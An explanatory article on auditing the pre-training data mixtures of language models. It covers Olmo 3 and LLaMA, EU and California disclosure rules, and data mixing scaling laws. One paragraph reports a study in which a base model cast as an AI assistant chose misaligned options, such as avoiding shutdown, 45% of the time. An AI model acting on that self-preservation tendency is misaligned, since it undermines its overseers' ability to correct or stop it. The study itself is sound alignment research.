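# Auditing the pre-training data mixture of a language model: what declared category weights reveal and how they can be checked

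## What a declared data mixture says

In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of a word. Developers gather the text from web pages, code repositories, books, scientific papers and encyclopaedias. They sort it into categories like these and decide what share of the training tokens each category should supply. The list of shares is the data mixture, and each share is a mixture weight.

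Some developers publish the category weights but keep nearly everything else about the data confidential. For example, a developer might declare a mixture of 80% web pages, 15% code, 4% books and 1% encyclopaedia. The developer makes many choices before arriving at these percentages, and several of those choices change what a percentage means.

### From the web to a training run

Fully open models are published with their data and code, so readers can follow the whole process. Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a good example because its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives counts for nearly every step.

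Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. It then applied filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which text to keep, remove or repeat. These removed spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English, which cut the collection by 84.6%. Ai2 then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained, and near-copies, which made up 23% of the rest. It also cut long passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers. This left about 9.7 billion documents.

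One classifier then sorted the remaining text into 24 topics and another scored its quality, which gave 480 bins. To decide how many tokens to draw from each bin, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different trial mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions, and fitted a statistical model to forecast the results of untried mixtures. Within each web topic, Ai2 also favoured pages with higher quality scores. In the report's example, the mixture omits the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and includes the top 5% seven times.

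The training mixture drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the number Ai2 started with. The published table has only one line for this whole process, which lists web pages at 76.1%.

### Three quantities that look alike

In their survey of the field, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, give the standard definition. Divide the corpus into *n* categories (papers often say "domains"). A mixture is a list of weights *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ, none of them negative, which add up to 1. Each *k*ᵢ is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from category *i*. The model therefore learns from the blend

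P = *k*₁P₁ + *k*₂P₂ + … + *k*ₙPₙ,

where Pᵢ stands for the text inside category *i*. Nothing in the definition ties *k*ᵢ to the amount of text the developer has in store. A developer can sample in proportion to the stock, and Chen and colleagues describe that as a common default, but it can also draw far more heavily on a small category that it values.

A percentage beside the word "encyclopaedia" could be the category's share of the stored text, its target weight (the share the developer intended to use), or its share of the tokens the model actually trained on. A full set of shares of this last kind is called the realised mixture.

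Suppose a developer has the stock of tokens shown in the table below and trains on 2,000 billion tokens at the weights quoted earlier. The number of times training passes over a category is the category's weight times the total training tokens, divided by the category's stock.

| Category | Stock (billion tokens) | Share of stock | Target weight | Tokens drawn (billion) | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
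| Web | 9,000 | 92.7% | 80% | 1,600 | 0.18 |
| Code | 600 | 6.2% | 15% | 300 | 0.5 |
| Books | 100 | 1.0% | 4% | 80 | 0.8 |
| Encyclopaedia | 5 | 0.05% | 1% | 20 | 4 |

The encyclopaedia makes up about 0.05% of the stored tokens but 1% of the training tokens, and the developer trains the model on it four times. If the developer had sampled each source in proportion to the amount stored, training would have included about 1 billion encyclopaedia tokens. If the developer draws web pages without repeats, more than four fifths of the stored web text is never used in training. Finding a particular page in the developer's storage therefore doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

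The realised mixture can drift from the target for ordinary reasons. Suppose the engineers decide late on that no category should repeat more than twice. The encyclopaedia then supplies 10 billion tokens and its share falls to 0.5%. If web pages fill the gap, their share rises to 80.5%. Each share has changed by only half a percentage point, but the model has read half as much of the encyclopaedia as the developer declared.

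Figures from development can also be misleading. While Ai2 was choosing its blend of programming languages for Olmo 3, it kept code at 25% of the trial mixture, but code makes up only 6.89% of the final mixture. Someone with only the interim design document would overestimate code's share by a factor of more than three.

The total length of training also matters, but it can't be worked out from the declared percentages, which can be the same for models trained for different lengths. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 trained the earlier OLMo 2 models on a single mix, with one pass over it for the smaller models, 1.2 passes for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

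Developers differ in what their published token counts include. For its 2024 dataset Dolma 1.7, Ai2 listed 2.3 trillion stored tokens in one column and the 1.7 trillion tokens of its preferred sample in another. The token column in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) includes repeats, so the 9 billion tokens listed for BookCorpusOpen, a collection of books, are about 1.5 billion tokens used six times.

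### A published recipe: LLaMA-1

Meta's description of the data mixture for its first LLaMA model is short and unusually complete. For each dataset, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the sampling weight, the number of passes in a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, and the size on disk. The last column here is calculated from those sizes.

| Dataset | Weight | Times read | Size on disk | Share of disk |
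|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web) | 67.0% | 1.10 | 3.3 TB | 69.5% |
| C4 (web) | 15.0% | 1.06 | 783 GB | 16.5% |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 GB | 6.9% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 GB | 1.7% |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 GB | 1.8% |
| ArXiv (papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 GB | 1.9% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.0% | 1.03 | 78 GB | 1.6% |

GitHub and Wikipedia carry the same weight, although the code takes up four times the space. Training went through Wikipedia about two and a half times and left a third of the code unused. These figures apply only to the two larger models. Meta trained the two smaller ones on 1 trillion tokens at the same weights, so their training must have gone through Wikipedia about 1.75 times.

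Touvron and colleagues also described their filters. For example, they kept only English CommonCrawl pages that a classifier labelled as similar to the pages Wikipedia cites as references, and only GitHub projects under one of three permissive licences. Five months later, Meta's model card for *Llama 2* (2023) summarised the training data only as 2 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources", without a breakdown.

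Unlike LLaMA's table, the one in *Olmo 3* lists both the tokens available from each source and the tokens used in training. Code accounts for 137 billion available tokens and 409 billion training tokens, so the model was trained on it about three times over. LLaMA repeated its Wikipedia data, but *Olmo 3* used only 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens available from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Ai2 reconstructed the published mixture from the data sampled during the training runs, so it is the actual mixture rather than a planned one. However, the table covers 5.93 trillion tokens, and Ai2 stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion.

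### Units, stages and labels

A weight also depends on whether developers measure text in tokens or bytes, because the number of bytes per token varies with the kind of text. If LLaMA's disk sizes refer to plain, uncompressed text, its table implies roughly 4 bytes per token for the web pages in C4 and 2.8 for scientific papers, which are full of formulae. The papers then make up 1.9% of the stock in bytes and about 2.6% in tokens. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) lists its corpora by percentage of bytes, so its figures can't be compared directly with LLaMA's weights.

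The meaning of a declared mixture also depends on which stage of training it covers. Many developers now end pre-training with mid-training, a shorter stage on a different and usually more selective mixture. In Olmo 3's mid-training, which lasted 100 billion tokens, web pages fell from 76% of the mixture to about 27%, code rose from 7% to 20%, and about 19% was synthetic mathematics, meaning text that other language models had written or rewritten. This change almost disappears when the two stages are pooled, because web pages make up 75% of the combined total and code 7%. A developer who declares only the pooled figures is being accurate but still hides the most deliberately chosen part of the training mixture.

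Pooling the training stages also gives different results for models that share a recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced five small open models in November 2026, lists 100 billion tokens of mid-training for every size, after pre-training on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens. Including a final stage of 100 billion tokens on long documents, mid-training makes up 16% of training tokens for the smallest model and 2% for the largest.

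Category labels can be hard to interpret because some describe where text came from and others describe what it is about. Chen and colleagues note that developers often define categories by source, meaning the site, dataset, licence deal or generating model that the text came from. "Web" is a source, while "science" is a kind of content that appears on web pages, in journals and in books. Olmo 3's table uses both kinds of label. Ai2 took a set of mathematical pages out of Common Crawl and listed it separately, at 2.56%, so those pages do not count towards the 76.1% for "web pages". Ai2 had already shifted the balance within that 76.1% strongly towards science and software, so adding up the table's lines does not show how much science the model read.

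### What developers can disclose, and to whom

Category weights are one of several things a developer might publish about training data. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure and says what each is best suited to. A list of data sources helps authors, publishers and others who want to assess rights. The exact mixture is useful for theoretical evaluation, the filtering method for replication, and the full dataset for open-source development. LLaMA's paper disclosed the first three, and Olmo 3 came with all four. A developer who declares only "80% web, 15% code" has disclosed a coarse version of the mixture and none of the rest. Blankvoort adds that under the index, disclosing any one of the four is satisfactory, so a model can count as open on data and still lack what a particular reader needs.

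How far anyone can test a declaration depends on access. Reviewers, meaning anyone outside the developer who examines one, fall roughly into three groups.

The public can examine what the developer publishes and the model itself. People can usually test the model only by sending it prompts and reading the replies. Sometimes the developer also releases the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, not the mixture weights. For Olmicro, Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a public review based on documents, and it grades developers on what they disclose, including about training data.

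A regulator can demand documents to the extent the law allows. An auditor under contract and bound by confidentiality can examine the developer's data files and training records within the contract's limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, treats deep and secure access to information as a condition of a serious audit and grades audits by the level of assurance they provide.

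### What a reviewer hopes to learn

Some reviewers care about copyright or privacy, while others want to predict what the model will be able to do and how it will tend to behave. Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through later stages called post-training. A base model's prior is what it tends to produce before post-training or a specific prompt steers it. For example, a base model trained on a lot of Python will tend to continue an ambiguous scrap of code as Python.

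A base model's priors also cover behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role, such as an AI assistant. "Aligned" here roughly means acting as the people responsible for the system intend. To measure this prior, they had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write scenarios based on texts about AI safety. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to a system with aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. A base model that they had trained on ordinary web text, and prompted as an AI assistant, picked the misaligned action 45% of the time on their main set of questions. This tendency was present before any post-training, but the figure only measures what a fairly small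 model predicts an AI will do when given two options, and it may not carry over to long real-world tasks.

An audit of a declared mixture therefore has to establish whether the declaration is true and, if it is, whether it is informative about the model's abilities and dispositions.

Readers have reason to doubt what developers declare about their training data. Microsoft said that it had trained its MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reported that the company's own technical paper listed Common Crawl among the sources. Microsoft's claim was about licences, not weights, and it could be checked only because the company had also published the more detailed technical paper. When a developer publishes only category weights, readers have no second document to compare them with.

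Even accurate weights don't show what each category contains. In the formula P = *k*₁P₁ + … + *k*ₙPₙ, the declaration supplies the *k*'s but not the P's, which depend on undisclosed sources and filters. Two developers could both accurately publish 80, 15, 4 and 1%, even if one had filled its web category with textbooks and reference pages and the other with forums and shop listings.

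## What developers must publish, and what they have published

Since 2 August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European Union market have had to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. This requirement, in Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers large language models and image generators, including openly released ones. Developers must fill in a fixed form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025).

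### The European template, field by field

The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, then gives the size of the training data for each modality (text, images, audio or video). For text, it ticks one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It can write in an approximate size instead. It also describes the languages and the types of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code, but doesn't have to give numbers for them.

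These sizes are for the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". That seems to mean the filtered dataset, not the tokens the developer draws from it, so an encyclopaedia used four times in training would count only once.

In the second part, the developer goes through its sources by type.

| Source type | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links; a general description of the rest |
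| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and in which modalities |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data from its own crawlers | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of website; a list of top domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models generated it |
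| Anything else | A description in prose |

A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the developer used in that modality, measured after filtering, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. A reader learns that each large text dataset makes up more than 3% of the public text, but not how much of the whole corpus was public.

The developer ranks the internet domains it crawled itself by the amount of content scraped and lists the top 10%. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers do not have to state the amount scraped from each domain. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, had proposed a weighted list for each modality, which would have been much more informative about the mixture.

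The domain list also has a large exemption. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web pages from there only has to name the archive. Ai2 would not have to list any domains for Olmo 3's web pages, which make up about three quarters of the model's pre-training mixture.

In the third part, on processing, developers describe how they respected website owners' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal content. The Commission expressly leaves out "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This exclusion would cover the quality scoring and repetition applied to Olmo 3's web pages. As the only partial exception, a developer that used just part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part.

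### Why the template contains no mixture weights

Developers do not have to give a mixture weight in any of these fields, and the omission is deliberate. Point 22 of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that they need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". They give only the size bands, which cover all sources combined. The summary also combines all stages of training, from pre-training to post-training.

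In a January 2025 draft of the template, the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, proposed that developers give an overall size per modality for licensed data, for other private datasets and for data they had crawled themselves. Readers could have used those figures to work out part of the stock by source type, but the final template has no fields for them. The Commission's general justification for the template's level of detail is the protection of trade secrets, including how developers curate their data.

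The remaining bands are very coarse. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the entries for 11 models in July 2026. Six were in the top band for text: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark, the Swiss model Apertus-70B and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, which developed SmolLM3, may well have chosen the right band, since a small model can train on a great deal of text. But the top band has no upper limit, so readers can't tell whether the Gemini corpus was the same size as SmolLM3's or twenty times larger.

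The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported "up to 19.2 billion tokens" of text for Bria 3.2. Meta's 1.4-trillion-token corpus for the first LLaMA would fall in the same band, although it is more than 70 times larger.

Maynard found the questions about source types more informative. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six types he compared, including public datasets and synthetic data, while Bria answered yes only to licensed data. But a developer would answer yes whether synthetic text made up 0.1% of its corpus or half of it.

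### What the AI Office can obtain in confidence

Developers must also keep technical documentation that they don't publish. According to Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it must cover the type and provenance of the training data, curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected the data. This is much more detailed than the public summary, particularly on filters. The annex doesn't list mixture weights either, but a regulator with the number of data points for each source could at least calculate each source's share of the stock of data.

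The AI Office can demand these documents under Article 91. It can also demand additional information it needs to assess compliance, as Mondaq, a legal news site, explains. It could request the category weights this way, but it would have to tie the request to a duty other than the public summary, which doesn't require them.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as including appointing independent experts and accessing the model through software interfaces or source code. Source code could include the scripts that set the sampling weights, if the AI Office reads the term that broadly. It is less clear that the power extends to stored training data.

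Developers risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if they ignore a request, answer it misleadingly, or fail to publish an adequate summary.

### From five summaries to eighty

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began, and few developers complied early. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

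To grade the documents, they broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its contact details. An evaluator scored each check as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second person verified the scores. They then averaged the scores, giving important checks more weight, into one grade for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it).

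| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, so a high grade does not mean that a reader learns much about the data. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency on six of the eight sections, but it trained only on licensed material, about which the template requires very little. The evaluators also did not compare the documents with the training data itself.

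*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the first count after enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, which includes Blankvoort and Pandit, published it on 7 August. Despite the title, the lab had evaluated 38 of the 39 summaries it had found. Typical grades were C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the release, so readers couldn't look up which pages it contained. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them.

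Later in August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be safer, because he is a lawyer who represents developers under the Act and says he saw the process first-hand. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies had to provide a summary and explain how they were complying with copyright rules.

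By early December 2026, the list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had grown to 80 summaries. In August the lab had found only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had since published theirs. Some of the increase came from developers publishing summaries for old models. Of the 16 summaries not yet graded, 12 were Microsoft's, including those for Phi-1 and Phi-2.

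The number of missing summaries also rose, from 20 to 46, as developers released more models and the lab extended its search. If each summary covers one model, which is only roughly true, developers had covered about 66% of the models on the lab's list in August and 63% in December. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 64 graded summaries, 15 received an A or B for transparency, 46 were in the C range and 3 were in the D range. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI was in the C range, and most of the top grades went to small or openly published models.

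### A full summary and a thin one

The summary for Apertus 1.5, an open model family from Switzerland, is among the most detailed. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens instead of relying on the size band. It names six large text datasets, with links and licences, and points to a full list of the rest. The developer says it removed websites that had opted out of common AI crawlers, including copies of those sites going back to 2013, and used a classifier to remove toxic documents.

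The institute still doesn't give any weights. One of the six text datasets is code. If all six pass the 3% threshold, code could make up from just over 3% to just under 85% of the public text. A reader who wants the actual mixture would have to rebuild it from the datasets and the preparation scripts, and the institute described the scripts for the new text data as "soon to come". It also said it used crawlers and synthetic data, but left out the details that should follow.

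The lab gave the original Apertus summary an A for transparency. The Apertus team told Blankvoort and colleagues that it would take their criticisms into account in the next summary, which received a B+.

Microsoft's file for Phi-4 was still at the bottom of the lab's table in December. Blankvoort and colleagues found it in the model's online repository under the title "Data Summary", with whole sections missing, including the one on user data. Microsoft should have stated whether it trained on public data, but instead wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The file scored 3.7% for transparency on public datasets and zero on crawled data.

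The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the Phi-4 file as a legal summary. The company released Phi-4 in December 2024, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Microsoft's more recent summaries for its MAI models got a C+ for transparency.

### California's law and the case against it

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

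*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main disclosures that AB 2013 requires. Developers must describe their data sources and the purpose of each, the number of data points, their cleaning and processing, and their use of synthetic data. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed the data. The paper's list does not include mixture weights. A developer that gave the number of data points for every source would reveal its stock of data, but AB 2013 sets no standard form for disclosures, so two developers' figures may not be comparable.

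xAI sued to block the law in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That left open whether the law is constitutional, a point that Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses.

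xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026, when outside groups were filing their briefs, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) put a decision later in the year. CAIDP supports the law. The March ruling left AB 2013 in force during the appeal, and CAIDP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index goes further than either law on data composition. Shen and colleagues describe ten data indicators in the index, including whether a developer discloses the composition, size, processing and curation of its data. But the index is voluntary, and a developer that keeps the composition secret only loses points. Shen and colleagues also object that the index doesn't make clear what each indicator is meant to achieve, such as protecting copyright or privacy.

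### Three gaps, and the lesson of food labels

That objection is part of Shen and colleagues' broader argument that data disclosure rules tend to fail in three ways. Lawmakers require disclosures that don't serve their stated goals (the specification gap), authorities don't ensure that developers disclose accurately (the enforcement gap), and disclosure doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands (the outcome gap).

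Their example of a specification gap is a person who wants to know whether their name is in a model's training data. A description of the dataset won't help, because the person needs a way to search it, and no current law requires developers to provide one. The European template also has a specification gap. In its notice, the European Commission hopes that the summaries will help companies that build on a model to judge the diversity of its data, and help researchers to evaluate its limitations and risks. Both groups would need to know how much of each kind of text the developer used, but point 22 allows developers to withhold this.

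Shen and colleagues also point out that developers can compensate for a skewed dataset by giving some of the text more weight in training. Even a complete list of sources would not show that they had done so.

Disclosure rules can go largely unenforced, as happened with American nutrition labels, which campaigners for AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. In practice, the accuracy of the labels depended on the companies that printed them and on occasional lawsuits from competitors.

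Shen and colleagues expected enforcement to be weakest in California. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, penalties under the state's unfair competition law reach only $2,500 per violation, and a developer that discloses fully gives copyright owners evidence for much more expensive lawsuits. They rated the EU's arrangements more highly, and events since then mostly support that judgment. The AI Office has a clear mandate, can impose large fines, and sent formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. The Commission has also opened a complaints channel where companies that build on other developers' models can report a missing summary. The number of published summaries rose from 5 to 80 in less than a year, though the legal deadline alone might have caused much of that increase.

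This progress is in getting developers to publish, whereas the food-label evidence is mainly about whether published information is true. The FDA learned of the 48% by testing the food. In Europe, the AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether particular content was used in training. The lab assigns its grades by reading the documents, so a developer that left out a large dataset could still receive an A. Shen and colleagues consider such omissions very difficult to detect because an investigator would first have to guess which dataset to look for.

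It is too early to judge the outcome gap. Most of the large developers' summaries score between C and D+ for usefulness, which is discouraging, but these grades reflect evaluators' opinions of what readers could do with a summary. They don't show whether any developer has changed its training data because it had to describe it publicly.

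## What category weights predict about a model's abilities

Few developers publish their category weights. When published weights are accurate, readers can learn something about the model's abilities, because a model usually gets better at predicting a kind of text when it trains on more of it. Researchers have measured this effect and written formulas for it, but the formulas contain constants that depend on the developer's own data, and readers who have only the weights don't know them.

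### Why the weights matter

A base model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign. A loss of 1.6 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 20%. Researchers can calculate the loss separately for each category, for example by testing the model on code they kept out of training.

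In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) propose an explanation for how weights affect these losses. They treat each category as a collection of skills, some common and some rare. Common skills, such as basic grammar and logic, occur in every category, so the model learns them under almost any mixture. Rare skills mostly belong to one category, and the model has room for only some of them, so it tends to learn those that reduce the overall loss most. If a developer raises the weight of code, the model learns more rare coding skills and fewer rare skills from other categories.

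Extra text also helps the model learn each skill more accurately. In Dai and Zheng's formula, this benefit depends on the number of tokens from the category, not on its weight alone. Both benefits have diminishing returns. Each additional example adds less than the one before, and each additional skill comes up less often.

### The data mixing law

The best-known formula comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, a paper they first posted in March 2024. With *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ as the category weights, they predict the loss on category *i* as

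Lᵢ = cᵢ + sᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁*k*₁ + tᵢ₂*k*₂ + … + tᵢₙ*k*ₙ).

The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and sᵢ sets the scale of the rest. Each tᵢⱼ measures how training on category *j* affects the loss on category *i*, and is negative if the training lowers that loss and positive if it raises it. The constants apply to one model size and one length of training.

Suppose a model is trained only on code and web pages, with invented constants. For the loss on code, c = 0.8 and s = 2.6, with t = −4.5 for training on code and −0.5 for training on web pages. At 15% code, the exponent is −4.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.85 = −1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.333, the loss on code is 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.333, or about 1.67. For the loss on web pages, c = 2.8 and s = 1.2, with t = −0.2 for training on code and −2.0 for training on web pages.

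| Code weight | Web weight | Loss on code | Loss on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.38 | 2.96 |
| 15% | 85% | 1.67 | 3.01 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.27 | 3.08 |
| 45% | 55% | 1.06 | 3.17 |

The first 15 percentage points of code reduce the loss on code by 0.71, the next 15 by 0.39 and the next 15 by 0.21. As the share of code grows, the loss on web pages rises, slowly at first and then faster. Even with no code in the mixture, the model can predict some code from what it learned on web pages.

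Developers find the constants for real data by fitting them to small trial runs, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Ye and colleagues trained on 32 mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages, for 30 billion tokens each. They fitted the formula to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the results of the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages.

A crude baseline guess, halfway between the highest and lowest losses in the fitting runs, had an average error of 0.88 for code but only 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages. The mixture therefore affected the loss on code far more than the loss on books or web pages, presumably because a model can learn much of the same English from either of those. A declared weight for code is likely to be more informative than one for books.

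Ye and colleagues also measured how training on each of five broad groups of text affected the model's loss on the others. Most pairs had little effect on each other, and the loss on a group depended mainly on how much of that group the model was trained on. But training on dialogue helped with internet text, and training on code and mathematics made the model worse at prose.

### Predicting larger models

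Developers want to run these experiments on small models and apply the results to a large one. To do this, Ye and colleagues first extrapolated each small model's loss to a larger size and a longer run. They then chose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and it matched the default mixture's final result in 73% of the training steps. But the best mixture for a small model isn't always the best for a large one. When they ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, at most 10 kept the same order relative to one another.

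Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put size and training length into the formula itself. In their simpler version, the loss on a given kind of text is

L = E + 1/(C₁*k*₁^γ₁ + … + Cₙ*k*ₙ^γₙ) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters, apart from the weights, are constants to fit. Here the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, the benefits of size and longer training depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change.

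They fitted both versions to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. The simpler version's average error was 0.31% of the loss on the web dataset C4, 1.17% on GitHub and 4.45% on Wikipedia. The second version cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the GitHub error to 2.51%. The errors are small, but the tests covered only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. The researchers also kept each category's weight above 10% in the fitting runs, so predictions for a category weighted at 1% would fall outside the range they fitted.

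Shukor and colleagues also gave standard tests to four 7-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures, because a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, scores ranged from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 37%. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, they ranged only from 70% to 72%. Mixture weights may therefore reveal much more about some abilities than others.

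Later comparisons disagree about which formula is best. Dai and Zheng tested several on 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 categories. On mixtures not used for fitting, the average relative error was 6.99% for Ye and colleagues' formula, 2.21% for a version of Shukor and colleagues' formula and 1.53% for their own. The first two had similar absolute errors, 0.059 and 0.052, which suggests that Ye and colleagues' formula did worst on categories with low losses.

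In *Olmix*, the study behind Olmo 3's mixture, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) instead preferred an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' formula. They compared methods by training 1-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures and measuring how well those models predicted the correct answers in 52 tests. They also checked whether mixtures rank in the same order when tested on tiny models as on 1-billion-parameter models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was about 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding about rankings, because mixtures with similar results can swap places without much effect on the correlation.

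*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) used the largest model in these tests, which has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion of them for each token. Mixtures chosen with its formula gave higher benchmark accuracy than those from rival methods. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers rarely publish comparable tests.

### When the data changes

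Predictions are harder to apply to different data because new sources or filters change the constants. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier mixing methods to inaccurate constants.

*Chameleon* (2025) trained a model on the SlimPajama dataset using category weights that Ye and colleagues had optimised for a different dataset. This model predicted scientific papers and code better than one trained with *Chameleon*'s own weights for SlimPajama, but it predicted books and web pages worse. *Chameleon* acknowledges that the borrowed weights may not have suited SlimPajama, so the test is better evidence about moving weights between datasets than about the formula used to optimise the weights.

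Developers may not have to start again each time a dataset changes. Chen, Murray and colleagues updated a dataset five times, ending with 64 categories. After each update, they kept the relative weights of the unchanged categories and ran new experiments only for the rest. This achieved 95% of the gain from recalculating everything, with 74% fewer small training runs. Outsiders don't have the earlier experiments to start from.

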